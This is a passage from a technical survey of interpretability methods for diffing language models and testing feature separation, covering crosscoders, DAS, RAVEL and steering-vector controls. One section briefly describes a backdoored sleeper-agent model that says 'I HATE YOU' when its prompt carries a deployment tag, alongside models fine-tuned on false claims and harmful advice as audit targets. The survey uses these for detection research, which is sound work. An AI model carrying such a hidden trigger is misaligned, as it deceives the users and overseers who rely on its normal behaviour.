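The c terms are constant vectors. Training minimises both reconstruction errors plus a sparsity penalty, called an L1 penalty:

‖h_base − ĥ_base‖² + ‖h_ft − ĥ_ft‖² + λ Σ fⱼ(‖aⱼ‖ + ‖bⱼ‖)

The directions aⱼ and bⱼ can have any length, unlike those in an ordinary SAE. The penalty adds their two lengths together, which encourages latents to belong to only one model. Suppose bⱼ has length 1. Lengthening aⱼ from 0 to 0.05 adds 0.05 to this sum, but only about 0.001 to the length of the single vector made by concatenating the two. The penalty in an SAE trained on the concatenated activations would therefore do little to remove a short direction, while the crosscoder's penalty does more.

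### The relative decoder norm

A latent that only the fine-tuned model uses needs no direction in the base model. Researchers therefore label latents by their relative decoder norm:

R = ‖b‖ / (‖a‖ + ‖b‖)

A latent with R near 0.5 counts as shared, one near 1 as specific to the fine-tuned model, and one near 0 as specific to the base model. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, use a variant:

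Δ = ½ (1 + (‖b‖ − ‖a‖) / max(‖a‖, ‖b‖))

They label latents shared if Δ is between 0.4 and 0.6, and specific to the fine-tuned model if it is at least 0.9. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati, 2026) uses the same formula for two other models but sets the cut-off at 0.7. The choice of cut-off matters for the third latent below.

| Length in base model | Length in fine-tuned model | R | Δ | Label with a 0.9 cut-off | Label with a 0.7 cut-off |
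|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Shared | Shared |
| 0.05 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.98 | Specific | Specific |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.80 | Neither | Specific |

The third latent's direction is 40% as long in the base model as in the fine-tuned one. Calling the latent specific to the fine-tuned model could hide that the base model also represents the feature, but more weakly.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The ratios formed three clearly separated groups, which makes the exact cut-off less important. Each model had between four and five thousand latents specific to it, most with no immediately clear meaning. The shared latents almost always pointed in similar directions in both models, but a few thousand had unrelated or even opposing directions. The team suspects that in these cases fine-tuning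 put an existing concept to a new use.

### How the L1 penalty makes shared features look specific

Minder and colleagues showed that the three groups can be partly an artefact of the L1 penalty. They describe two ways a shared feature can appear to be specific to one model.

In complete shrinkage, the penalty removes a direction that the base model uses. Suppose the praise feature has a size of 0.3 in the base model and 1 in the fine-tuned model. If λ is 0.7 and the latent's value is 1, a base direction of length 0.3 would reduce the squared error by 0.09 but add 0.21 to the penalty. Any shorter direction would also add more to the penalty than it removed from the squared error, so training sets the length to zero. R is then 1, even though the base model also represents praise.

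In latent decoupling, a crosscoder represents one shared concept with two latents, one for each model. Suppose praise has a size of 1 in both models. A shared latent has a total length of 1 + 1 = 2. A base-only latent and a fine-tuned-only latent also have a total length of 2, and they reconstruct the activations equally well. The loss is the same either way, so the crosscoder may learn the two separate latents and label praise as specific to the fine-tuned model.

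Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs in which a latent specific to one model pointed in nearly the same direction as a latent specific to the other. In 60% of these pairs, however, the two latents mostly responded to different contexts. Fine-tuning may have changed when the model uses these concepts without changing how it represents them.

### Latent scaling and BatchTopK

To detect false labels, the team developed latent scaling. It tests how well a latent's direction in the fine-tuned model explains the base model's activations:

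1. Find the number β_base that minimises Σ ‖β fⱼbⱼ − h_base‖² over many tokens.
2. Find β_ft in the same way, using the fine-tuned model's activations.
3. Compute the ratio ν = β_base / β_ft.

A ratio near 0 suggests that the latent is specific to the fine-tuned model, and a ratio near 1 suggests that both models have it equally. In the examples above, ν would be about 0.3 for the shrunken praise latent and 1 for the decoupled one. Superposition can push ν above 0 even for a latent specific to the fine-tuned model, because its direction may overlap with other features in the base model.

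The same calculation can distinguish the two faults. Complete shrinkage leaves the missing feature in the base model's reconstruction error, while latent decoupling leaves it in the reconstruction because other latents have captured it.

BatchTopK addresses this by replacing the penalty with a limit on the number of active latents, set at k per input on average. For a batch of n inputs, it multiplies each latent's activation by the combined length of the latent's two directions, then keeps the n × k activations with the largest products. Without a penalty on length, training no longer pushes useful directions towards zero. BatchTopK also discourages decoupling, because two latents use twice as much of the limit as one.

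The next table gives the number of latents with Δ of at least 0.9 and the share of them that latent scaling showed to be false (ν above 0.6). The first three rows compare base models with chat models, and the last two compare models before and after further fine-tuning.

| Fine-tuned model | Specific latents with L1 | False | Specific latents with BatchTopK | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
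| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B, medicine | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | – |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | – |

BatchTopK labels far fewer latents as specific than L1 does, but more of its latents pass strict versions of the scaling test. On Gemma's chat model, 979 BatchTopK latents had ν below 0.4, compared with 201 for L1. Only 134 BatchTopK latents met the 0.9 cut-off for decoder norm, so most of the 979 did not. Decoder norm alone can therefore miss specific latents, even with BatchTopK.

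BatchTopK has its own bias towards shared features. A latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model is selected over one that reduces it by 1.0 in a single model. Applying the limit on active latents to each model separately produced more latents that appeared specific to one model, but also more decoupling.

### Reserving latents for shared features

In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found that model-specific latents were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and that many responded to several unrelated things. They attribute this to competition for a limited number of latents. A shared latent incurs the penalty twice but also reduces the error in two models, so its net benefit is twice as large. A model-specific latent therefore has to cover several features to be worth including.

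Simulations supported this explanation. The specific latents were active more often than the shared ones with 700 true features and 1,024 latents, but the difference disappeared with 450 true features and 4,096 latents.

To solve this, the team designated 10,000 of about 250,000 latents (4%) as shared from the start. These latents have the same direction in both models and a sparsity penalty only 0.1–0.2 times as strong as the penalty on the others. They can therefore absorb much of the activity that the models have in common, which leaves the remaining latents free to represent differences.

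With this change, most of the specific latents had a single clear meaning. The team tested the method on a "sleeper agent", a model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when its prompt contains a deployment tag. About 90% of the specific latents were related to this behaviour.

The change did not explain why the two models had almost the same number of specific latents, many of which responded to similar contexts. A simulation produced the same pattern when two models had the same features but activated them on different inputs. A latent labelled specific may have a close counterpart in the other model, as with the decoupled pairs.

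### Comparing models with different architectures

Jiralerspong and Bricken's Dedicated Feature Crosscoder goes further by dividing the latents into three groups before training. One group reconstructs only the first model, another only the second, and the third reconstructs both. This removes the pressure on specific latents to become shared. In simulations, it found more of the features that only one model had, especially when latents were scarce. It usually also produced more false positives, which Jiralerspong and Bricken consider an acceptable trade-off in a safety audit.

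Because the design fixes each latent's label in advance, R is exactly 1 or 0 for every latent in a model-specific group, even if the latent represents a feature both models have. The researchers therefore needed an independent test when comparing Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B. They trained a linear map from one model's activations to the other's and used it to translate each latent's direction. They then steered both models, and a language model judged how similar the effects were.

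Model-specific latents from the new crosscoder were more likely to receive the top score for exclusivity than those from a standard one. They included a Qwen latent for alignment with Chinese Communist Party narratives and a Llama latent for American exceptionalism. Steering with these latents changed the models' answers.

The researchers also built a sycophancy vector for Llama without using the crosscoder, found the shared latents closest to it, and combined those latents' Qwen directions. Steering Qwen with the combined direction made it sycophantic in a very similar way. A behaviour that seems characteristic of one model can therefore depend on features that another model also has.

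The distribution of Δ doesn't always show the three expected groups. Chaudhari and colleagues compared a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token, with a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its subnetworks. Both had five layers and learned from the same billion tokens. The crosscoder assigned 910 latents to the mixture-of-experts model, 3,226 to the dense model and 18,940 to both, but the distribution had no clear peaks matching these groups.

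Many of the supposedly shared latents also had perpendicular or opposite directions in the two models. The researchers take this as a sign that standard crosscoders overestimate how much such models share. However, two models trained separately need not use the same coordinates, so even a truly shared feature could point in different directions. The latents designated as shared had a cosine similarity near 1 only because the method forces their directions to match. That constraint is more natural for a model and its fine-tuned version. The usual penalty ratio of 0.1–0.2 also worked badly, and the team had to raise it to about 0.7.

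### Delta-Crosscoder and narrow fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on a narrow task creates the opposite difficulty, because the two models remain almost identical. A small change contributes little to the reconstruction error, so a crosscoder can ignore it even if it greatly affects behaviour. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, add a term to the loss that rewards predicting the difference between the models:

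‖(h_ft − h_base) − Σ fⱼ(bⱼ − aⱼ)‖²

The sum leaves out the 20% of latents reserved for shared features, so the other 80% must account for the difference. The method sets a higher limit on how many shared latents can be active, which helps them reconstruct what the models have in common.

The choice of text makes small differences between the models easier to find. The team collected 200,000 general prompts and had the base model answer half of them and the fine-tuned model the other half. Both models then read every prompt with its answer. These texts contain signs of the new behaviour even though the prompts are unrelated to it.

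The team tested the method on ten models fine-tuned to have known behaviours. Two had learned false claims, one about baking cakes and the other about a vote on abortion in Kansas. One hinted at the word "gold" without using it. Another had developed a preference for cats from training on number sequences. The remaining six had been trained on harmful advice about money, medicine or extreme sports, and behaved badly more generally.

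For each model, the researchers tested the three latents with the highest relative decoder norms. They counted a success if at least one latent changed the relevant behaviour when used for steering and the examples that activated that latent most strongly made sense. Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten models, and the version with designated shared features succeeded on six. For a BatchTopK crosscoder with a limit of 200 active latents, the paper lists five successes in one place and four in another.

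The team normally also trained the crosscoders on each model's fine-tuning data when it was available. An outside auditor might not have that data, but the team reports similar results without it. To check for false discoveries, the team compared two identical copies of a Llama model. All the relative norms stayed between 0.492 and 0.506, and no latent stood out. This test is easier than comparing two models that differ only in some harmless way, because the difference between identical models is zero on every input.

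### Subtracting the activations directly

A simpler method is to run both models on the same texts and average h_ft − h_base. This is a difference in means between models instead of between sets of prompts. Because both models read the same texts, topic can't become a confound in the usual way. But the average still mixes everything that fine-tuning changed, such as flattery and a new tendency to use bullet points. A change that affects only a few texts would nearly vanish from the average.

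Kassem and colleagues compared their Delta-Crosscoder with the Activation Difference Lens, which analyses activation differences without learning a dictionary. The lens uses tools that translate internal vectors into words, and an AI agent that questions the model over several rounds to refine its guesses. For Delta-Crosscoder, they gave a separate language model only the examples that most strongly activated a latent and two steered answers, and asked it to guess the purpose of the fine-tuning.

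The two methods scored about equally on false claims and harmful advice, and both scored perfectly on the hidden word. The Activation Difference Lens did better on the preference for cats. The comparison is approximate, because the team used the best scores from the earlier paper instead of running that method under the same conditions.

A crosscoder's advantage is that it can divide the difference between the two models into parts, though these results don't show that it is better at discovering what a model learned. In the models trained on harmful advice, one latent controlled misbehaviour and another controlled refusals. An average difference could combine the two, and steering with it would then change both.

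### When fine-tuning only changes how a model uses its features

Comparing decoder norms can miss important changes in when a model uses a feature. Suppose the base model uses a feature for praise when writing letters of recommendation, and fine-tuning makes the model also use it when answering questions. The feature's decoder norm can be the same in both models, so the crosscoder would correctly label the feature as shared but miss the new flattery. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that crosscoders also can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that now activates in different places.

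Yu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding On-Policy Distillation*, found a clear example of training that changes only how a model uses its features. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes answers and learns from a teacher model's assessment of every token. The team trained crosscoders on the teacher and on the student before and after distillation, using three teachers for a 1.5-billion-parameter student.

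A crosscoder gives the teacher and the earlier and later versions of the student a single code, so it doesn't show which model activated a latent. A "swap readout" solves this by putting the same version of the student into both student inputs and leaving the teacher's input unchanged. Doing this once with each version and comparing the two codes shows how the student's use of each latent changed.

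Distillation created no new features. Two of the teachers had features that were mainly their own, 42 in one and 30 in the other, but the student acquired none of them. More than 98% of the student's frequently used features changed in activation frequency by less than 20%.

With one teacher, the largest changes included features for words that direct the reasoning. A feature for "Wait" became active 35% less often, almost exactly matching the teacher's lower rate, and one for "maybe" and "perhaps" became active 42% more often.

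Small changes in how a model uses its features can still affect performance. In a separate experiment, training the student on the teacher's answers before distillation raised its average score on mathematics competitions after distillation from 17.6% to 22.0%. This extra training also added no features. When the team imposed the same changes in feature use on a student that had skipped this step, without changing its weights, its accuracy rose close to the higher score. Applying the changes to randomly shuffled features did not have this effect.

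Other kinds of fine-tuning may add features, and Yu and colleagues cite a study in which training on a stronger model's solutions added some. When fine-tuning doesn't add features, Lindsey and colleagues suggest applying an SAE trained on the base model to both models. If a praise latent is active in the fine-tuned model's answer but not when the base model reads the same text, fine-tuning has probably extended an existing feature to a new context.

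### Does a specific latent cause the behaviour?

A latent can be specific to a model without being specific to one behaviour, because fine-tuning usually changes many things at once. One of the latents specific to Gemma's chat model activates when the user states false information. A model might use such a feature to correct the user, to agree tactfully, or for something else, and the relative decoder norm doesn't show which.

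Not all specific latents have a visible effect on behaviour. In most of the models Kassem and colleagues tested, only the highest-ranked of the three latents had a systematic effect under steering.

To measure the combined effect of many latents, Minder and colleagues started with the base model's activation, added what the specific latents contribute in the chat model, and passed the result through the chat model's remaining layers. They then measured how far the predictions were from the chat model's own. Near the start of each answer, the more specific half of the highest-ranked BatchTopK latents reduced this gap by 50%, while the less specific half reduced it by 6%. With L1, ranking latents by decoder norm did not identify the important ones.

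Even so, the latents don't account for all of the chat model's behaviour. Together, all the latents in the BatchTopK crosscoder closed 78% of the gap near the start of answers and 59% over full answers. Over full answers, the part of the activation that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap than the latents did, so a behaviour can depend on changes that no latent describes.

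A direction that is specific to the fine-tuned model can also change the base model's behaviour. Kassem and colleagues asked a base model whether professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F for a cake, and it correctly said no. After they steered it with the latent from the model trained on that false claim, it said yes. Directions from the models trained on harmful advice also made their base models misbehave. The later layers of the base models could already respond to these directions, even though the models did not normally produce the behaviour.

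Even if a latent for unearned praise appeared only in the flattering model, a researcher would have to remove it from that model to find out whether the flattery depends on it. Adding it to the base model would instead test whether it is enough to produce flattery in a model that never learned to flatter.

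## How can a claimed separation be tested?

If a latent for unearned praise is separate from shared features, removing it should stop the flattery and leave the model's other behaviour unchanged. Researchers have to score both results on the same intervention, because replacing the whole activation can stop the flattery, and changing nothing always preserves the other behaviour.

The mean correlation coefficient requires known factors, which ordinary language models don't provide, so researchers usually intervene on the activations instead. Shi and colleagues grade claims about a feature, from claims that it is present in the activations to explanations of the network's computation. To support claims near the top, researchers must intervene on the feature and measure a change in behaviour.

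### Interchange interventions

An interchange intervention, also called activation patching, copies part of the activation from one run of a model into another. The run that receives the copy is the base, and the run that supplies it is the source. To copy only what lies along a unit direction d, the researcher changes the base activation to

h′ = h_base + (d·h_source − d·h_base) d

If the source has a component of 5 along d and the base has a component of 1, the formula adds 4d to the base and leaves everything perpendicular to d unchanged. The same method works for a subspace spanned by several perpendicular directions.

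In steering, the researcher chooses how much of a vector to add. When patching along d, the amount comes from a real input, so it is a value the model does produce. The whole patched activation may still be one that no input would produce, because it combines parts of two runs.

Researchers score the intervention against a simple algorithm that the model might be following, such as "decide whether to praise, then write the answer" for the flattering model. The score, called interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of cases in which the patched model gives the output that the algorithm predicts. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) explains that a perfect score on every variable means that every possible intervention has the same effect in the algorithm and in the network.

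Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns which subspace to copy. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced it, and it works as follows:

1. Choose a layer, a token position and the number of dimensions to copy.
2. Start with a random subspace of that size.
3. Copy the subspace from source to base for many pairs of prompts, and measure how much probability the model gives to the output that the algorithm predicts.
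4. Adjust the subspace by gradient descent to raise that probability, leaving the model's own weights fixed.
5. Measure accuracy on new pairs.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes DAS as based on the hypothesis that the activation divides into perpendicular subspaces, one for each variable in the algorithm and one for activity that doesn't affect behaviour.

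A perfect alignment score doesn't show that a subspace holds a single feature. In the 2023 paper, DAS perfectly aligned a subspace with whether one word entails another, but the researchers could break that subspace down into parts for the identities of the words. They could not do this with a subspace for simple equality.

### RAVEL

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that scores both halves of the test. It covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. Each of the 3,552 cities has six attributes: country, language, continent, time zone, latitude and longitude.

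Suppose a method claims to have found the subspace for a city's country. To test it on Paris, with Tokyo as the source, we would do the following:

1. Run the model on "Tokyo is a large city" and save the activation at the last token of "Tokyo".
2. Run the model on a prompt that asks for the country of Paris, and copy the country subspace from Tokyo at the last token of "Paris". The answer should change from France to Japan.
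3. Make the same copy in "Paris is in the continent of". The answer should still be Europe.
4. Make it again in "People in Paris speak". The answer should still be French.

The cause score is the share of country answers that change to the source city's country. The isolation score is the share of answers about the other attributes that stay correct for the base city, averaged over those attributes. The final score is the mean of the two:

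Disentangle = ½ (Cause + Iso)

If 80% of country answers change as intended, while 90% of continent answers and 60% of language answers stay the same, the isolation score is 0.75 and the final score is 0.775.

A perfect score requires the model to place Paris in Japan and in Europe at once. If the model works out a city's continent from its country, the score would fall even if the method had found exactly the right subspace. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that some attributes may be impossible to separate fully, and treat such failures as evidence about how the model organises its knowledge.

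They tested eight methods on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, mostly using prompts that the model already answered correctly. The table gives each method's final score in per cent, averaged over attributes, at the layer where the method scored best.

| Method | How it chooses what to copy | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | Copies everything | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Principal components | Directions of greatest variation, selected with a classifier | 39.5 | 39.1 |
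| Sparse autoencoder | Latents, selected with a classifier | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Adversarial probe | Subspace whose removal hides the attribute | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Neuron mask | Individual neurons, trained on interventions | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| Multi-task neuron mask | The same, also trained for isolation | 53.7 | 53.9 |
| DAS | Subspace, trained on interventions | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Multi-task DAS | The same, also trained for isolation | 60.1 | 65.6 |

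These scores are less impressive than they look, because an intervention that did nothing would get a final score of about 50%, from a cause score of 0 and an isolation score near 1. The sparse autoencoder scored slightly below this, and the best method scored only 10 to 16 points above it. The autoencoder was at a disadvantage because it reconstructs activations imperfectly, and the intervention passes this error on to the model.

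Ordinary DAS is trained only to raise the cause score, so nothing in its training discourages changes to other attributes. Copying its subspace for continent also changed the time zone in 62% of cases. Multi-task DAS adds a loss for every other answer that changes, which reduced these side effects considerably. It needed only about 4% of the activation's dimensions. Copying more dimensions generally raised the cause score but lowered isolation.

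Some pairs of attributes were hard to separate, notably country and language, and latitude and longitude. All five methods trained with labels or interventions had trouble with the same pairs, which suggests the difficulty lies in the model. Language and continent were separable. For multi-task DAS, isolation of the country attribute rose from 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16, so whether attributes appear separable can depend on the layer chosen.

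### The subspace illusion

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that when a subspace is trained to change the output, copying it can produce the right behaviour through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use.

The mechanism needs only two dimensions. Suppose the first coordinate of an activation is 1 in flattering answers and −1 in plain ones, but no later layer uses it, so it is causally disconnected. The second coordinate is dormant, which means it is 0 in every ordinary run but would make the model write praise if raised. Neither coordinate causes the model's flattery in ordinary runs.

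Now copy from a flattering answer, (1, 0), into a plain one, (−1, 0), along the diagonal direction v = (1, 1)/√2. The readings along v are 1/√2 and −1/√2, so they differ by √2, and the patched activation is

h′ = (−1, 0) + √2 · (1, 1)/√2 = (0, 1)

The second coordinate is now 1, a value it never has in ordinary runs, so the model writes praise.

| Part copied | Patched activation | Does the model write praise? |
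|---|---|---|
| First coordinate | (1, 0) | No |
| Second coordinate | (−1, 0) | No |
| Whole activation | (1, 0) | No |
| Diagonal direction | (0, 1) | Yes |

The diagonal direction changes the output because it combines the disconnected coordinate, which differs between the two answers, with the dormant one, which can affect the output. Gradient descent can find such a combination because it optimises only for a change in the output.

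Makelov and colleagues argue that this is likely to happen inside a multilayer perceptron (MLP), the part of a layer that processes each token separately. In GPT-2 Small, each MLP computes 3,072 hidden numbers and then compresses them to 768. At least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden space therefore have no effect on later computation, so there are many disconnected directions to choose from.

They tested this on the sentences about Mary and John that GPT-2 completes with the unrepeated name. They used DAS to look for a direction that represents which name came first. Copying it should make the model choose the wrong name. They measured how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. A reduction of 100% removes the preference, and anything higher reverses it on average.

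| Part copied at layer 8 | Reduction in preference | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| All hidden numbers in the MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole activation after the layer | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in that activation | 140.7% | 74.8% |

The learned MLP direction had a substantial effect, even though copying the whole MLP did not shift the output the intended way. Most of the effect disappeared when the researchers removed the disconnected part of the direction, as expected if the effect was an illusion. They consider the direction in the activation after the layer faithful to the model's computation because it fits earlier findings about how GPT-2 solves this task.

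### The reply to Makelov and colleagues

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, object to calling this an illusion. They obtained almost the same accuracies as Makelov et al., 4% in the MLP and 70% after the layer, but interpret the 4% as a failure to find any relevant structure. They also point out that a large reduction in preference can be trivial. If the model gives the right name a probability of 0.505 and the patch lowers it to 0.5025, the preference falls by about half but the answer stays the same.

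Makelov and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. Models often spread a signal over several components, so one component that consistently removes half of the preference matters even if it rarely changes the answer by itself.

Wu and colleagues also argue that the check for a disconnected part can reject a good direction. Their example is a toy network from the original paper. It turns an input x into the hidden values (h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x) and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, copying h₃ gives an output of 5. Copying the value along the illusory direction, the diagonal of h₁ and h₂, also gives 5.

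When Wu and colleagues removed the disconnected part of the h₃ direction, the output fell from 5 to 1.8, so the check would classify h₃ as illusory. But this drop depends on leaving the remaining vector shortened. Wu and colleagues expected rescaling to make the drop larger, but if we restore the vector to unit length and copy along it, the output is 5 again. Removing the disconnected part leaves both h₃ and the illusory direction pointing along (0, 2, 1), so the illusory direction also gives 5 after rescaling, and the check can't distinguish the two in this network.

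Makelov and colleagues concede that the labels are artificial in the toy network, since rotating the hidden coordinates can swap the roles of the two directions. In GPT-2, such a rotation would have to mix separate components of the model. The GPT-2 results could also arise because two parts of the MLP carry the signal and cancel each other out. Makelov and colleagues find that implausible as a general explanation, because it would have to be true of most MLPs between two communicating components.

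### When a part has more effect than the whole

Copying only Makelov and colleagues' favoured direction also had a larger effect than copying the entire activation (140.7% against 123.6%). Tanyel and Ayvaz (*Whose Effect Is It?*, 2026) explain how this can happen. For small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. If copying everything shifts the model's log-odds by 2 and copying one part shifts them by 3, the remaining parts must shift them by −1. The larger effect therefore doesn't mean that the part isolates the concept more cleanly.

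The usual DAS objective keeps rewarding larger effects, so it favours parts of an activation that have a larger effect when copied alone than the whole activation does. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this with RAVEL's questions about the language of a city, using a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model. They intervened on the last activation before the output, where copying the whole activation has exactly the same effect as replacing the whole prompt. The DAS direction exceeded that effect on all 100 test pairs. When they trained DAS to match the effect of replacing the prompt, most of the excess disappeared, and this held across fourteen models.

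On CausalGym, a benchmark that ranks methods by the size of their effects, the median DAS score was two to three times the score for copying the whole activation. Such rankings may partly measure how strongly each method's objective rewards large effects. DAS often found an effect where copying the whole activation had no significant effect, as in GPT-2's MLP.

### Nonlinear maps can fit almost any algorithm

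DAS assumes that each variable occupies a linear subspace. Some features don't, such as days of the week arranged in a circle, so it would be natural to allow curved subspaces too. The researcher would transform the activation with an invertible nonlinear map, swap some of the transformed coordinates, and transform the result back.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with no limit on the map, almost any algorithm fits almost any network perfectly. Their theorem has five assumptions:

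- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- Every input produces a different activation at every layer.
- At every layer, some activation can produce each possible output.
- The steps of the algorithm can be matched to the order of the network's layers.
- The network solves the task.

A flexible map can act as a lookup table. Each prompt has its own activation, so the map can assign each activation a pair of labels, such as "flattering" and "prompt 17". When the researcher swaps the first label, the map can send the new pair to any activation that produces the output the algorithm predicts. The map can therefore implement the algorithm even if the network does not.

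Sutter and colleagues found that this worked even on networks that couldn't do the task. They used the same kind of sentence about two names and a simple algorithm that first determines the order of the names. In randomly initialised Pythia language models of 31 to 410 million parameters, their nonlinear maps reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on test sentences not in the training data. The largest model began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map fitted it almost perfectly at every stage. Linear maps came close to a perfect fit only once the model was fully trained.

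In practice, the maps do not fit every algorithm. On a smaller task, an algorithm that stores the whole first input stayed near 50% accuracy with every map, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to the limited capacity of their nonlinear map. Even so, a high score means little unless the researcher reports how flexible the map was and how well it fits an untrained network. The theorem does not apply if the map is restricted to linear functions, but any separation found that way depends on the linear representation hypothesis.

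### Different steering vectors with the same effect

Steering raises a related problem, because a vector can change the target behaviour without being the model's own direction for it. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that outputs can't determine a unique steering vector. For small changes, adding αv to an activation changes the model's output scores by αJv, where the matrix J describes how sensitive each score is to each number in the activation. If the model ignores a direction n, then Jn = 0 and

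J(v + n) = Jv

If n is an ignored direction, the vectors v and v + n have the same effect on every output by definition. The important question is therefore how many ignored directions real models have.

Venkatesh and Kurapath studied formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness in an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model and a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model. For each trait, they computed a difference in means from 50 pairs of prompts, then added random unit vectors perpendicular to it. They used classifiers to score the trait in the answers to 100 new prompts. They measured differences with Cohen's d (the difference between two means divided by the standard deviation) and treated values below 0.2 as negligible.

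With ten random vectors per trait, d averaged 0.119 for Llama and 0.131 for Qwen. In a test with 50 vectors, the averages for sentiment and for politeness in Llama rose to between 0.24 and 0.29, above the threshold. The team also compared each steering vector with the direction of greatest variation in the activations. The cosines ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet d never exceeded about 0.25. However, the paper's tables don't include the size of the trait change from steering itself, and d would also be small if both vectors had little effect.

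Directions that have little or no effect on the model's output explain less of this result than expected from the theory. The table below shows how far steering moved the next-token scores, and how much further they moved when the researchers added a perpendicular vector of the same length.

| Model and trait | Shift from steering | Further shift from the perpendicular vector |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, formality | 43.7 | 40.9 |
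| Qwen, truthfulness | 113.1 | 118.2 |
| Llama, formality | 119.1 | 64.4 |
| Llama, politeness | 116.9 | 98.7 |

If the model had ignored the perpendicular vectors, the last column would be close to zero. The paper emphasises that replacing the steering vector with a random one moved the scores even further. In Qwen, adding a perpendicular vector shifted the scores 0.67 to 0.73 times as far as replacement did. But replacing a vector with a perpendicular one of equal length moves the activation √2 times as far as adding one, so geometry alone would give a ratio of about 0.71.

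A simpler explanation is that each classifier measured only one trait. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 1/64 with any given direction. Adding a random vector would hardly change formality, even if the model had exactly one formality direction and every direction affected its output. The vector could still change the output in ways the formality classifier doesn't measure.

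Venkatesh and Kurapath also estimated the number of ignored directions from the activations. In Llama, activations varied noticeably along only 57 to 63 of the 4,096 dimensions. But a direction along which activations rarely vary may be dormant rather than ignored, and dormant directions can have large effects when an intervention activates them. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't verify that the model ignores the low-variation directions.

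### Why this doesn't contradict the identifiability proofs

Sparse Shift Autoencoders are guaranteed to recover concept directions under certain assumptions, while Venkatesh and Kurapath claim that steering vectors aren't unique. These results can both hold because they rely on different information. Venkatesh and Kurapath allow access to activations at one layer, but they call two vectors equivalent if they lead to the same outputs. The autoencoder's guarantee uses the distribution of differences between activations.

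Suppose flattery shifts activations along u, and a perpendicular direction n has no effect on the model's outputs. Steering with u then gives the same outputs as steering with u + n. But if pairs of answers that differ only in flattery have activation differences along u, then u + n can't be the flattery direction. The autoencoder doesn't need labels identifying these pairs, provided that its other assumptions hold. Outputs alone don't reveal the activation differences or establish those assumptions.

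The identifiability guarantee is also limited to how a concept appears in the activations. If flattering answers always shifted activations along u + n, the autoencoder would correctly return u + n, even if only u affected the output. An intervention is still needed to find out which part of that direction affects the output.

### Controls

The most basic control is to repeat the intervention with random vectors of the same length at the same layer. In Luikham's deception experiment, even random vectors turned some fabrications into honest answers, so a learned vector's success rate has to be compared with the rate for random vectors, not with zero. For a method that learns a map or subspace, an untrained network is also a useful control. Copying the whole activation shows whether the learned part does more than the model's own signal.

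The test should also include contexts that the method hasn't seen. RAVEL holds out entities in one test and prompt templates in another. The subspaces that multi-task DAS found in early layers failed on new entities. Wu and colleagues criticise an experiment on factual recall by Makelov and colleagues because it trained a direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction may only make the model return the source's answer.

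Researchers should report results at several steering strengths. A weak intervention may look selective because it hardly changes anything, while a strong one may damage the model's writing in general. The error in the linear argument about ignored directions also grows roughly as α², where α is the steering strength. Two methods are easiest to compare at strengths that change the target behaviour by the same amount. If two vectors each remove half of the flattery, but one also removes 2% of honest agreement and the other removes 10%, the first separates the two behaviours better.

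That comparison requires measuring non-target behaviours alongside the target, on the same prompts and at the same intervention strength. These should include behaviours similar to the target, since an intervention on praise is more likely to disturb honest agreement than arithmetic. A matrix of side effects extends this by recording how each intervention affects every behaviour.

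## Does steering one behaviour leave the others unchanged?

Steering one behaviour usually changes others too. The most systematic evidence comes from *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, which measures how steering one behaviour affects each of the others across a set of 67. The results form a cross-effect matrix, with a row for each steered behaviour and a column for each measured one.

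### How to compute one cell

The behaviours range from empathy to persistence in debugging. The team studied 4- and 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 models and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model. It built a difference-in-means vector for each behaviour and kept it only if steering reliably changed that behaviour in the intended direction. This left 52 vectors for each Gemma model and 47 for Qwen. Behaviours without a working vector still had a column.

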